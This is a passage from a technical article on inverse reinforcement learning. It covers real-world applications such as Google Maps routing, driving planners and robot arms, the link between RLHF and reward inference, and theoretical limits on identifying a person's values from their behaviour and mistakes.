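The inferred reward raised exact matches from 44.8% to 55.6% for mopeds and scooters in a smaller set of test cities. In August 2026, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* still described the project as the largest published real-world application of IRL.

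Google had a practical reason to infer a reward rather than a policy. The reward of a road segment is the same wherever the driver is going, so a computer can calculate it once, store it and run an ordinary route search for each request. A learned policy would have to run again at every step of every trip, which Barnes and colleagues considered too slow.

Most of the improvement came from making the reward more detailed. In the test cities, maximum entropy IRL with a simple linear reward matched 45.2% of car trips. Adding a neural network and a separate parameter for every road segment, about 360 million in all, raised this to 50.1%. A new algorithm raised it further to 50.3%. It models drivers as weighing all the possible routes over the next ten road segments and following the route that seems best after that. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people may plan this way.

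But many of those parameters do not describe anyone's preferences. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because of a gate that was never closed. Drivers used the road anyway, and the model learned a large bonus for it that cancelled the map's penalty. The bonus improves the app's directions, but it corrects a map error and does not show that drivers especially like that road. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that their model will learn some rewards that do not reflect users' true preferences. Some trips may also reflect the app's own suggestions, since every driver in the data had navigation switched on.

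The model has separate parameters for each region, and a model trained in one region predicts less well in another. This suggests that it learns local habits, but it does not learn about individuals. Ziebart and colleagues wrote in 2008 that one could easily personalise route recommendations by watching a single user, but Barnes and colleagues still listed personalisation as future work in 2023.

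### Self-driving cars and robot arms

*Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues, 2022) presented the first planner based on IRL to drive a car in dense city traffic. The team, at the self-driving car company Motional, trained the planner on more than 500 hours of expert driving in Las Vegas. The planner proposes many paths, discards the unsafe ones with a simple filter, and scores the rest with a reward inferred by maximum entropy IRL.

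Its successor replaces the proposals with a tree search, which explores possible sequences of moves to find a promising set of safe paths. The planner then uses the inferred reward to pick the most human-like path. In *TreeIRL*, Tomov, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested the planner in large simulations and on more than 500 miles of real driving around Las Vegas. It had the best overall balance of safety, progress, comfort and resemblance to human driving among the planners they compared. In both systems, IRL mostly determines driving style, because another part of the planner has already removed the paths it classifies as dangerous.

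Researchers also use inferred rewards to simulate other drivers. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) reviews this work and describes one method that infers personalised rewards by sorting drivers' behaviour by intention. This method comes closer to inferring one person's values than Google Maps does, but it covers only how someone drives.

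Robot arms were harder, because an IRL algorithm that learns a reward and a policy together can need thousands of practice runs. In *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation*, Han, Nemekhbold and colleagues (2026) taught real arms simple tasks from scratch. Learning to pick up an object and place it elsewhere took under 40 minutes. Their system, MPAIL2, receives the robot's sensor recordings from a demonstration, but not the motor commands. It trains a reward network to score the demonstrations higher than the robot's own attempts. Meanwhile, it learns to predict the results of the robot's actions and uses those predictions to plan.

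The researchers compared MPAIL2 with behavioural cloning, which also received the motor commands, and with a reinforcement learning method that received both the commands and a reward. The table gives average success rates over three training runs.

| Task | MPAIL2, best version | MPAIL2, final version | Behavioural cloning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a block | 100% | 62% | 94% | 0% |
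| Pick and place | 82% | 68% | 12% | 0% |
| Put a mug on a plate | 55% | 35% | 34% | 0% |

The researchers found the best version by testing versions saved during training. Without such tests, a user would have to rely on the final version, which did worse than cloning on the block and about as well on the mug. On pick and place, both versions did much better than cloning, partly because MPAIL2 learned within about ten minutes to try again after a missed grasp.

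The system's training also helped with a related task. After learning to pick and place in one direction, it reached 94% in the opposite direction, compared with 53% when trained from scratch. However, the researchers transferred the whole system, not just the reward, and they think much of the gain probably came from what it had learned about how objects look and move, so the reward may have contributed little.

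*Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) recovers the reward only in a final step, which avoids training a reward and a policy against each other. In a simulated maze and a simulated kitchen, policies trained on its rewards had the best or nearly the best results in most settings. On two tasks that were more complex, including spinning a pen in a robot hand, the paper tested only whether the reward could distinguish good attempts from bad ones.

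### Reward inference from comparisons

RLHF uses a different kind of evidence. A language model writes two answers, A and B, to the same prompt, and a rater picks the better one. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two answers, Boltzmann rationality gives

P(A preferred to B) = exp(beta × r(A)) / (exp(beta × r(A)) + exp(beta × r(B)))

As in maximum entropy IRL, the scale of the rewards can absorb beta. Dividing the top and bottom by exp(r(A)) then gives the Bradley–Terry formula:

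P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

The probability that the rater picks A depends only on the difference between the two answers' rewards. If the rewards are equal, the rater picks A half the time. If A's reward is higher by 1, the rater picks A 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 3, 95% of the time.

Developers train a neural network, the reward model, to assign the highest possible probability to the raters' actual choices. With two options and no later consequences, this is the same calculation as maximum entropy IRL, so if raters prefer A to B in 75% of comparisons, the reward gap is 1.10, as it was for the coffee drinker. Developers then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for differing too much from the original model.

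RLHF and IRL both assume that people choose noisily according to a hidden reward, but RLHF learns from judgements of outputs, while IRL learns from behaviour. Learning from judgements helps when judging is easier than doing. Someone who can't write a sonnet can still say which of two sonnets they prefer. But when the rater can't tell which answer is better, as with medical advice they can't check, the reward model learns which answer looks better to them.

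RLHF also usually fits one reward model to the choices of many raters. Suppose that 70 out of 100 raters always prefer the shorter of two answers and the other 30 always prefer the longer one. The shorter answer's fitted reward will be higher by log(70/30), or about 0.85. The difference would be the same if all 100 raters each picked the shorter answer 70% of the time, so the reward doesn't show whether raters disagree with each other or are individually undecided. A language model that maximises this reward will write short answers even for the 30 raters who prefer long ones.

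Standard RLHF also doesn't explicitly estimate what the particular user values. The cleaning machine had a probability for each value of theta and updated it when the study door closed. A reward model gives an answer the same score whoever is asking. A chatbot can still adapt to what a user writes, and it may ask a question if raters liked such questions. But it has no explicit probability distribution over that user's theta with which to calculate how useful the question would be.

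### Language models that learn by IRL

Before applying RLHF, developers usually fine-tune a language model on examples of good answers by training it to predict each next token (a word or part of a word). This is behavioural cloning, with the text so far as the state and the next token as the action. As is usual with cloning, once the model makes a mistake, it is continuing a text unlike its examples, so further mistakes become more likely.

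Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, combined this step with IRL. For each token in an example, their method minimises

−log P(token) + lambda × (V(s) + log P(token) − gamma × V(s′))²

Here V(s) and V(s′) are the estimated values of the text before and after the token. If lambda is zero, only ordinary fine-tuning remains. Under the softened equations of maximum causal entropy, the expression in brackets is the reward that would explain the choice of token. The second term keeps this reward small and makes the model account for where each token leads.

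The researchers tested the method on summarization, translation and school mathematics, using models with 250 million to 3 billion parameters, tiny by 2026 standards. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, it improved task performance slightly and made the answers noticeably more varied. It could learn from a fixed set of examples, without the slow step of generating new text. For the smallest model, each update took 196 milliseconds, compared with 189 for ordinary fine-tuning.

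They also compared the inferred rewards with standard quality scores, using a version of the method that learned partly from the model's own text. Across its answers, the correlation was 0.64 for summaries, 0.43 for translations and 0.17 for mathematics. Ordinary fine-tuning gave correlations near zero. The researchers suggest that the correlation was lowest for mathematics because that score depends only on the final number, so most of the text doesn't affect it. The scores for summaries and translations measure overlap with a reference text, so a high correlation means that the reward has captured something about a good summary, which is very different from what a particular reader wants.

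### Reconstructing a model's reward

IRL can also help an auditor infer the reward a language model was trained on. Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Learning from Failures* on models whose reward they knew. They used RLHF to train small language models, with up to 410 million parameters, to avoid toxic text, using a published toxicity classifier as the reward. They then gave the same prompts to the original and trained versions of each model, treated the trained version's answer as the preferred one, and fitted a reward to the resulting 20,000 pairs per model.

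Their method puts extra emphasis on "failures", the pairs of answers that the fitted reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. The maximum entropy version fits the reward using Bradley–Terry with an adjustable beta, and gives failures either a higher beta or more weight. Either change pushes the reward to separate the answers in those pairs more clearly.

When Patel and colleagues retrained a model on the rewards their method inferred, about 6% of its outputs were toxic, compared with 9% for rewards from standard IRL and 4% for the true reward. The inferred reward was useful, but not always more accurate. On the largest model, the version of the method that classified answers best inferred a reward further from the true one than standard maximum entropy IRL did (0.82 against 0.71 on a distance measure that ignores differences in scale). A version that could consult toxicity labels reduced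 the distance to 0.63, but someone auditing a model for unknown goals would not have such labels. Patel and colleagues prove that their extra constraints leave fewer candidate rewards, but the remaining candidates can still be further from the truth, for instance if a "failure" is a pair in which the trained model's answer really was no better.

### What these successes have in common

In each case, someone had already chosen the overall task, such as making the helicopter roll or having the arm move the block. Google Maps takes the destination as given, so it can learn that people avoid unpaved roads but not why they are making the trip or whether they wanted to make it.

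The designers also knew roughly what mattered. They could list road types, turns and travel times, or errors in a helicopter's position. MPAIL2 works from camera images and needs no such list, but its tabletop scenes contain little that anyone would care about except the objects in the task. In most cases, the demonstrators were also good at what they were showing. Abbeel and colleagues had an exceptional pilot and could discard his worse flights. A machine learning what someone wants from life has no obvious way to decide which weeks of that person's behavior to discard.

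None of these systems has inferred how one person weighs different parts of life, such as a higher salary against evenings with their children. None has inferred how much a person cares about other people's interests when these conflict with their own, or what they would want in a situation they have never faced. The helicopter system learned from one individual, but it inferred a flight path.

Success was also easy to check, by seeing whether the block was in place or whether the predicted route matched the driver's. These checks only test behaviour, and a reward can produce the right behaviour for the wrong reasons, as it did at the gate in Nottingham. Of the studies described here, only Patel and colleagues compared an inferred reward directly with the true one. They could do so because the true reward came from a toxicity classifier, whereas there is no such record of what a person values.

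## How much would the behaviour of a perfectly rational person reveal?

With no record of what a person values, the machine has only their behaviour as evidence. Suppose the person never makes a mistake, and the machine can observe them indefinitely and has an exact model of how the environment responds to each action. Identifiability is the question of whether such data could single out the true reward function. Data from a single environment usually can't.

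### Zero rewards and changes of scale

Ng and Russell's algorithm avoided the zero reward, which fits any behaviour, only because they chose to favour rewards with a wide margin. Amin and Singh (2016) show in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the zero reward remains a candidate after any number of experiments in any number of environments. No algorithm is guaranteed to recognise indifference either. Someone who cares about nothing may happen to behave exactly like someone who loves clean floors, so an algorithm that always identified the indifferent person would sometimes misjudge the person who loves clean floors.

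The problem disappears if we assume that indifferent people choose at random. Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that under maximum entropy, which makes this assumption, a constant reward cannot explain every behaviour. Under this assumption, someone who wipes the kitchen every night must care about something.

Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to each, also leaves the best policy unchanged in every environment. If four states are worth 1, 2, 3 and 4, the values 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 describe the same incentives. Amin and Singh compare this to counting in dollars or cents. They call such ambiguity "representational" and consider it superficial. It is harmless when a machine serves one person, but matters when a machine has to compare people. Amin and Singh call the remaining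 ambiguity "experimental". It arises when two rewards both explain what the person did in one environment but would lead to different behaviour in another.

### Potential shaping

One can also move reward from one step of a path to another. Give each state a number, Phi(s), called its potential, with zero for any state that ends the task. Then define a new reward for each step from s to s′:

R′ = R + gamma·Phi(s′) − Phi(s)

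The person receives a bonus for reaching a state and pays it back on leaving. Over a run that starts in s0, the shaping terms add up to

(gamma·Phi(s1) − Phi(s0)) + gamma·(gamma·Phi(s2) − Phi(s1)) + gamma²·(gamma·Phi(s3) − Phi(s2)) + …

The term gamma·Phi(s1) appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and so does every later term. Only −Phi(s0) is left. (If the run never ends, the last uncancelled term shrinks to zero because of the discounting.) The return from s0 therefore changes by the same amount whatever the person does next. If Q(s, a) is the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, then

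Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Phi(s)

Every action in a state loses the same amount, so the ranking of the actions doesn't change. The gaps between them don't change either, so a Boltzmann-rational person would also behave exactly as before. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) credits this transformation to a 1999 paper by Ng, Harada and Russell.

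Suppose the person walks to a junction, A. Going forward leads to a square, B, and then to a café worth 1. A detour leads to a kiosk worth 0.5. Gamma is 0.9, Phi(B) is 5, and Phi is zero everywhere else.

| | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Forward from A to B | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 |
| Forward from B to the café | 1 | 1 + 0 − 5 = −4 |
| Detour from A to the kiosk | 0.5 | 0.5 |
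| Return from going forward | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | 4.5 + 0.9 × (−4) = 0.9 |
| Return from the detour | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Taken literally, the shaped reward describes someone who loves walking to the square and hates going on to the café. But the returns are the same under both rewards, so we can't tell from the person's walks which description is right.

Now suppose building work closes the path, so going forward from A leads to a worthless dead end. Under the true reward, the detour is worth 0.5 and going forward is worth 0. A machine that has stored 4.5 as the reward for going forward from A would still send the person into the dead end.

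The machine would have chosen the detour if it had recorded the reward by the state reached as well as the action. The bonus was for arriving at B, so the shaping term for walking into the dead end would then have been zero. Potential shaping in this form preserves the best policy in every environment with the same discount factor, but the problem returns if the discount factor changes. For a less patient person with a gamma of 0.4, going forward to the café is worth 0.4 and the detour is better, while the shaped reward still gives 4.5 − 0.4 × 4 = 2.9 for going forward.

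Recording the state reached also creates a new ambiguity. Before the building work, going forward from A never led to a dead end, so the person's behaviour put no limit on the reward for that step. Ambiguity also arises when chance decides the outcome. Suppose an action leads to either of two equally likely results, both truly worth 0. Rewards of +1,000 and −1,000 have the same average and produce the same behaviour. If the chances shift to 51% and 49%, the average under these rewards becomes 20, while the true average is still 0. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the new environment responds differently, for any set of action values there is a reward that produces them and is consistent with the old behaviour.

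### What behaviour does determine

A perfect optimiser's behaviour reveals little about their values. The person who always walks to the café shows that the kiosk is worth less than 0.9 to them, but it could be worth 0.89 or −1,000. A person who sometimes takes the kiosk reveals more, if the machine knows beta. With a beta of 1, the person goes forward 60% of the time, and the logarithm of the odds gives the gap of 0.4 between the two returns. Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited data from a Boltzmann-rational person determine the reward up to potential shaping and the kind of redistribution among outcomes just described. Occasional errors of a known kind therefore make a person's values easier to infer, and most of the positive results assume such errors.

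Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, measure what is still missing when the reward depends on the state and action. They assume that the person follows the softened equations of maximum causal entropy. One can then assign any long-run value v(s) to each state, and exactly one reward will produce both those values and the observed behaviour:

R(s, a) = (1/beta) × log P(a | s) + v(s) − gamma × expected v(s′)

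In an environment with 100 states and five actions, the machine has to find 500 rewards. The person's choices supply only 400 independent numbers, four per state, because the five probabilities in each state must add up to one. That leaves 100 unknowns, one for each state. Cao and colleagues explain that behaviour depends on both the immediate reward of an action and the value of where it leads, and that watching one policy in one environment doesn't separate the two. One way to fill in the missing numbers is with a reference point like GenPQR's, such as assuming that doing nothing is worth zero.

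A deadline can sometimes make a person's behaviour reveal more about their rewards. At the last decision before the deadline, the person's choice depends only on immediate rewards. Each earlier decision also depends on one more step of the future. Kim and colleagues study this case for deterministic environments in which every action in every state can eventually follow every other. They prove that if the deadline is distant enough and the reward stays the same over time, behaviour determines the reward up to a constant exactly when the environment is aperiodic, meaning that no whole number above 1 divides the length of every loop.

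Otherwise, different rewards can lead to the same behaviour. Suppose someone has to alternate between kitchen and study, spending one hour in each. Raising the reward for each hour in the kitchen and lowering it by the same amount for each hour in the study wouldn't change any decision, since they can't spend more time in either. Giving them the option to stay put is enough to break this pattern. Kim and colleagues therefore advise neuroscientists who study mice in mazes to let the mouse stand still. Their theorem also requires the observer to know the deadline, which is more realistic for a maze than for most of what a person does.

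Behaviour also can't reveal preferences about things the person has no influence over. In another example from Kim and colleagues, one state is worth 10 more than all the others, but the next state is random whatever the agent does, so the agent acts exactly as it would if every state were worth the same. Similarly, if someone cares a great deal about sunshine but can't affect how much of it they get, their actions will not show it.

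### When the ambiguity does harm

Whether this ambiguity matters depends on what the machine will do with the reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) works out which uses are safe despite it. The table assumes that data is unlimited and that a perfect optimiser sometimes takes each of the actions that tie for best.

| Use of the inferred reward | Learned from a perfect optimiser | Learned from a Boltzmann-rational person |
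|---|---|---|
| Find the best policy in the same environment | Safe | Safe |
| Rank all policies in the same environment | Not safe, except in trivial cases | Safe |
| Plan in an environment that responds differently | No guarantee | No guarantee |
| Plan with a different discount factor | No guarantee | No guarantee |

A machine that will always work in the same flat can ignore potential shaping. The ranking matters when the machine can't carry out the best policy. If it can't reach either the café or the kiosk, and has only seen the person choose the café, it has no evidence about which of the remaining options they would prefer.

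Skalse and Abate prove that the guarantee fails for any change in how the environment responds, however small, if rewards may depend on the state reached. Their result concerns the worst case among all the rewards that fit the data. An algorithm biased towards small rewards would never pick +1,000 and −1,000 when zero fits equally well, and the rewards it infers may still work well after the change. But its success would then depend on that bias being right for this person, which the old behaviour can't confirm.

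A different kind of data, comparisons between short fragments of behaviour, can remove much of the ambiguity. Skalse and colleagues consider a person who makes these comparisons with Boltzmann noise and a known beta. Unlimited comparisons determine the reward of every possible step. For instance, the machine could ask the walker to choose either to walk to the square and stop there or not to walk at all. With a beta of 1, the walker would pick the walk half the time under the true reward, which makes both options worth 0, and 99% of the time under the shaped reward.

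The noise is necessary here too, because without it comparisons reveal only an order, which can't be used to work out how much risk the person would accept to get the better outcome. The method also requires the person to judge each fragment only by what happens in it. If they picture the coffee that usually follows the walk to the square, their answers will again mix the reward of a step with the value of where it leads.

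### Several environments

The most direct remedy is to watch the person in a different environment. Amin and Singh give the example of an agent that always takes the shortest path to square x in a maze. Square y might also be rewarding, but the agent has no reason to stop there. If the experimenter moves the walls so that x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4, and the agent goes to y, its choice shows that y is rewarding and how y's reward compares with x's.

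Cao and colleagues prove that behaviour in two environments can be enough to determine the reward up to a constant, provided the same reward drives behaviour in both and the environments differ sufficiently in how they respond to actions or in the discount factor. In the walk to the café, a person with the true reward and a beta of 1 goes forward 60% of the time before the building work, and 38% of the time afterwards if they know about the dead end. Under the shaped reward, they would go forward 98% of the time afterwards. The log-odds fall from 0.4 to −0.5, a drop of 0.9. The only change is that going forward no longer leads to B, so the drop must be the discounted value of being at B, which makes B worth 1. The reward for the step follows by subtraction.

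With finite data, the environments need to be clearly different. If they are nearly alike, a small error in estimating the person's choices can cause a large error in the inferred reward. Varying the discount factor is also less useful when studying one person, since it requires observing them when they are more and less patient.

How many environments are necessary if the experimenter can choose them freely? Amin and Singh describe a procedure for rewards that depend only on the state:

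1. Offer the agent a choice between two states, for many pairs at once, and keep the winners. Repeat until one state is left, which is the best. Find the worst in the same way.
2. For every other state, offer a choice between staying there and a gamble between the best and the worst. Adjust the odds of the gamble, halving the range each time, until the agent is almost indifferent.

The odds at which the agent is indifferent give the state's position on the scale from worst to best. For 1,000 states and an accuracy of 1%, this takes about 27 experiments. Amin and Singh concede that nobody can rearrange the world so freely, and also analyse the case where the experimenter must choose from a fixed set of environments. In a test on a 10 × 10 grid where the true rewards were 0, 1 or 10, they tried many versions of Ng and Russell's method on single environments. Even the best was off by more than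 5 on at least one square.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) proved how quickly a machine can learn by choosing from such a set. The method calculates how strongly the demonstrator's behaviour in each environment would respond to changes in the reward. It then requests a demonstration in the environment that would reveal most about the most uncertain parts of the reward. After a warm-up that goes through all the environments in turn, the worst loss in any of them is roughly inversely proportional to the number of demonstrations.

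In one experiment, the method chose from 100 random mazes. Without the warm-up, it needed 20 demonstrations to match the result of going through the mazes in order with 100 demonstrations. It often chose mazes with no solution. In these mazes, the demonstrator can't reach any goal and wanders at random, which shows that all the squares within reach are worth the same.

Villin and colleagues also tested rewards on 1,000 new environments, after 100 demonstrations in a set of ten very different ones.

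| Method | Worst loss in a new environment |
|---|---|
| IRL, choosing environments without a warm-up | 0.126 |
| IRL, choosing environments after a warm-up | 0.136 |
| IRL, taking the ten environments in turn | 0.196 |
| Behavioural cloning in one environment | 0.200 |
| IRL in one environment | 0.244 |

The usual argument for inferring a reward instead of copying behaviour is that the reward transfers to new conditions. Here, a reward inferred in one environment transferred worse than copied behaviour, and inferred rewards transferred better only when the demonstrations were varied. Choosing among the ten environments brought no benefit when they all revealed the same things about the reward.

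Villin and colleagues show that if a new situation depends on something that none of the available environments can reveal, part of the error remains however many demonstrations the machine sees. Their experiments also use small environments and assume a known beta and a reward that is linear in known features. With a real person, changing the environment is also harder. An experimenter can easily rebuild a maze, but few people would want a machine to block their way home to find out how much they like being there. According to *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), the ambiguity remains in the original version of CIRL, even though the person cooperates, because it considers only one environment.

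### Assumptions in place of environments

A designer who can't vary the environment can instead assume that the reward is simple. In *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) do this for rewards that may change over time, which leave even more to identify. They assume that the reward changes as rarely as possible (a sparsity prior). Their algorithm works backwards from the end of the task, extending each period for as long as one constant reward can explain the behaviour before starting a new period. They prove that this finds the smallest possible number of changes in a reasonable computing time. In a different version, they assume that the reward combines as few features as possible, and the algorithm also works out what those features are.

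Using the sparsity prior requires a lot of data. Shehab and colleagues tested it on a 5 × 5 grid over 50 time steps, with five changes of reward. The algorithm found all five changes when it was given the agent's exact policy. When it had to estimate the policy from demonstrations, it needed 8 million to find them all. With 200,000, it found about one of the five. A person making one decision per second, day and night, would take almost 13 years to make the 400 million decisions in 8 million demonstrations.

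Rewards inferred with the few-features prior also worked nearly as well as the true reward in two altered grids. In this test, the algorithm was given the exact policy, and the true reward consisted of two features. The data cannot establish whether a person's values are this simple, because the algorithm will return the simplest explanation either way.

### What the person believes

All these results assume that the machine knows what the person expects each action to do. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, drop this assumption but make the task easier by letting the observer see the agent's utility. They find that even then the observer often cannot predict what the agent will do in new conditions, because different beliefs about how the world works can lead to the same behaviour until conditions change.

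Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical AI system that chooses between two treatments and has learned exactly how each affects ordinary patients. It must then choose for patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure. Bellot and colleagues construct two internal models that agree on everything observed so far. For the new patients, the treatments have average utilities of 0.2 and 0.8 in one model, and 0.8 and 0.4 in the other. An observer can't tell which model the system uses, so can't predict which treatment it will choose.

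Their theorem gives exactly when an observer can rule out a decision. Broadly, this is easier if the new condition was already common in the old data, for instance if most of the ordinary patients had already had that blood pressure. The paper is about AI systems, but the argument requires only an agent that maximises utility according to its own model of the world, so it applies equally to a rational person.

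This limit is less severe for a machine that serves someone, because if it knows the person's reward and has an accurate model of the world, it can plan well without predicting what the person would have done. But it still has to learn the reward, and a new environment only helps if the machine knows what the person believes about it. Suppose the walker hasn't heard about the building work and goes forward from A as usual, into the dead end. They have made no error of reasoning, but a machine that assumes they knew about the closure will count the move as evidence that they like going forward for its own sake, as the shaped reward implied.

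## Can a person's values be told apart from their mistakes?

The walker who ends up in the dead end reasons well from a false belief, but people also reason badly. They give in to temptation, underestimate how long their work will take and judge risks poorly. These errors tend to go in a consistent direction, so they don't average out as random noise does. A machine that observes someone eating cake every evening has to infer whether the cake is worth it to them or eating it is a mistake.

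### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a pair: a reward function R and a planner p. The planner is the process, with all its errors, that turns a reward function into a policy. A pair fits the person if

p(R) = the observed policy

They assume that the machine knows the environment and what the person would do in every state, where a state can include everything that has happened so far. The machine can therefore predict every action and has nothing more to learn by watching. It only has to split the policy into p and R.

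Their first theorem is that every reward function is compatible with the person's observed behaviour. The one-line proof pairs each reward function with a planner that produces the observed policy whatever reward it is given. For example, a planner that always eats the cake fits someone who loves cake, hates it or cares only about stamps. Watching a rational person in enough environments can remove most of the ambiguity, but this doesn't help when the person may be irrational, because a planner that ignores the reward can match their behaviour in every environment.

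The same problem arises with more realistic planners. Suppose eating the cake gives 3 units of pleasure now but harms the person's health later, and the person multiplies the later harm by a weight w when deciding. Someone with a w of 1 and a harm of 2 scores the cake at 3 − 2 = 1 and eats it. Someone impulsive, with a w of 0.4 and a harm of 5, also scores it at 3 − 0.4 × 5 = 1 and eats it, but ends up 2 worse off.

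The machine could ask each of them to order next week's dessert today. The impulsive person would decline, because the low weight would now apply to the pleasure as well as the cost. The other would order the cake. This test works if those are the only two candidates. But someone who isn't impulsive, loves cake and likes to look disciplined when ordering would also decline today and eat the cake next week.

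The machine has to calculate how likely the behaviour is under each reward function. To do this, it adds up the behaviour's probabilities under every possible planner, weighted by how plausible each planner is. It can't learn those weights from behaviour, so in the earlier examples the designer supplied them by assuming Boltzmann rationality or that 80% of people who hate noise would shut the study door.

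Armstrong and Mindermann see this as an instance of David Hume's is–ought problem, which is that one can't derive what ought to be from what is without a further assumption. The machine will treat R as its instructions, so deciding which parts of someone's behaviour to treat as instructions and which as errors is partly a judgement about what ought to happen, even though the person's wants are arguably just another fact about them.

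### How much the machine could lose

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt et al., 2017) proves that no policy, however cautious, does tolerably well whatever the person wants. A policy's regret is the best possible return under the true reward minus the return the policy earns. For any policy, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward function.

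The proof pairs each reward R with its negative, −R. Let M and m be the highest and lowest returns any policy can achieve under R, and let v be the return of the machine's policy under R. If R is the true reward, the regret is M − v. If −R is the true reward, the best possible return is −m and the machine gets −v, so the regret is v − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one of them is (M − m)/2 or more. Choosing the R with the widest range between M and m gives the theorem.

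*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives an example with two states. The true reward is 1 in one of them, but the machine doesn't know which. In the worst case, no policy does better than alternating between the two, which loses half of the attainable value. This bound doesn't estimate what a machine would lose with a typical person, because it covers every possible reward function, including a wish for ill health.

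### Why simple explanations do not help

The usual way to deal with such theorems is to prefer simple hypotheses, as Occam's razor recommends. A planner that ignores what the person wants and happens to eat cake every evening sounds contrived, so a preference for simplicity might be expected to rule it out. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it (its Kolmogorov complexity), and construct three absurd pairs that are very simple:

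- An indifferent planner, which follows the observed policy whatever the reward, with a reward of zero everywhere.
- A greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does in each state and 0 for anything else.
- An anti-greedy planner, which takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else.

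Running p on R produces the policy, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy. Each of the three absurd pairs is the policy plus a few lines of code, so each is nearly as simple as a fitting pair can be.

Reversing the signs of a sensible planner-reward pair adds just as little complexity. Let −p be the planner that does with any reward what p would do with the negative of that reward. Then −p applied to −R gives the same policy as p applied to R, because the two minus signs cancel. Someone who pursues their goals fairly well therefore behaves exactly like someone who has the opposite goals and is equally good at working against them.

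Suppose someone eats cake every evening while meaning to diet. All the pairs in this table fit this behavior, but a machine trying to help would act very differently under each.

| Planner | Reward | What the machine would do |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | Cake is worth its cost to health | Keep the cupboard stocked with cake |
| Impulsive | Health matters more than cake | Keep cake out of the flat |
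| Indifferent | Zero everywhere | Anything at all |
| Greedy | 1 for whatever the person does | Change nothing, since the person already gets the maximum |
| Anti-greedy | −1 for whatever the person does | Stop the person from doing whatever they were about to do |
| Impulsive, with both signs reversed | Ill health is good and pleasure is bad | Undermine the person's health |

Other measures of simplicity don't remove the problem. Penalising slow programs doesn't exclude the indifferent planner, which runs as fast as the policy. The greedy planner seems slower, because it has to check the reward of every action, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that a planner able to read the reward's code can take a shortcut. Requiring only the reward or only the planner to be simple doesn't help either, since a reward of zero and a greedy planner are both about as simple as possible. Requiring the planner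 and the reward to be about equally complex rules out the three absurd pairs, but probably not a mixture that uses the indifferent planner in some states and the greedy planner in others.

### Where the argument is informal

The length of a program depends on the programming language. One could design a language in which the character "0" stands for the true planner and reward, and every other pair takes a million characters. To exclude such languages, Armstrong and Mindermann call a language "c-reasonable" if each of four conversions adds at most c to the length of the program. Three of them turn any fitting pair into one of the three absurd pairs, and the fourth turns it into its sign-reversed version. They prove that in such a language, the absurd pairs are within c of the simplest fitting pair in length, and the sign-reversed pair is within c of the original. They rely on intuition to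 judge how small c must be for a language to count as reasonable.

If each extra bit halves a pair's probability, a pair that is ten bits longer is about a thousand times less probable, so the size of c matters. Occam's razor could strongly favour one sign over the other, but it might favour the wrong one. Control engineers usually write costs to be minimised, while economists write utilities to be maximised, and a language designed for costs could make the sign-reversed version shorter.

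Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the reasonable pair, the one that matches human judgements about what counts as a mistake, is more complex than the absurd ones. One of their arguments is that such a pair must contain a lot of detail about biases. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable pair would have to specify the size of this error for each product and each person. They also point out that people have studied human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple way to derive it from behaviour.

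These arguments show that the reasonable pair is complex, but not that it is more complex than the alternatives. Human behaviour is complex too, and the shortest program that reproduces it might work by running something like a real planner on a real reward. In that case the reasonable pair would be the simplest, and each absurd pair would be slightly more complex, because it would have to contain the reasonable one. The conjecture could therefore be false, but the result about reversed signs doesn't depend on it.

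The same argument applies to separating the laws of nature from the initial conditions of the universe. A law that does nothing, combined with initial conditions that list every event in history, would fit all the data. This matters less in physics, because physicists mainly want to predict events, and a wrong split that makes the right predictions does little harm. A machine needs the right split between a person's values and mistakes in order to help, even if it already predicts the person perfectly.

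### What people say about their own errors

Telling a person's values apart from their mistakes always requires what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption. This is a belief about the planner or the reward that can't come from observation, but that favours some of the planner-reward pairs that fit the person's behaviour over others. People must share many such assumptions, since they often agree about what others want and when they are being irrational.

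One such assumption is that people can report their own mistakes. The person eating the cake may say that they mean to diet. Speaking is also behaviour, so the machine needs a planner that explains the words as well as the eating. The person may say it because others expect them to. Believing them means assuming that their words are a better guide to their values than their eating is.

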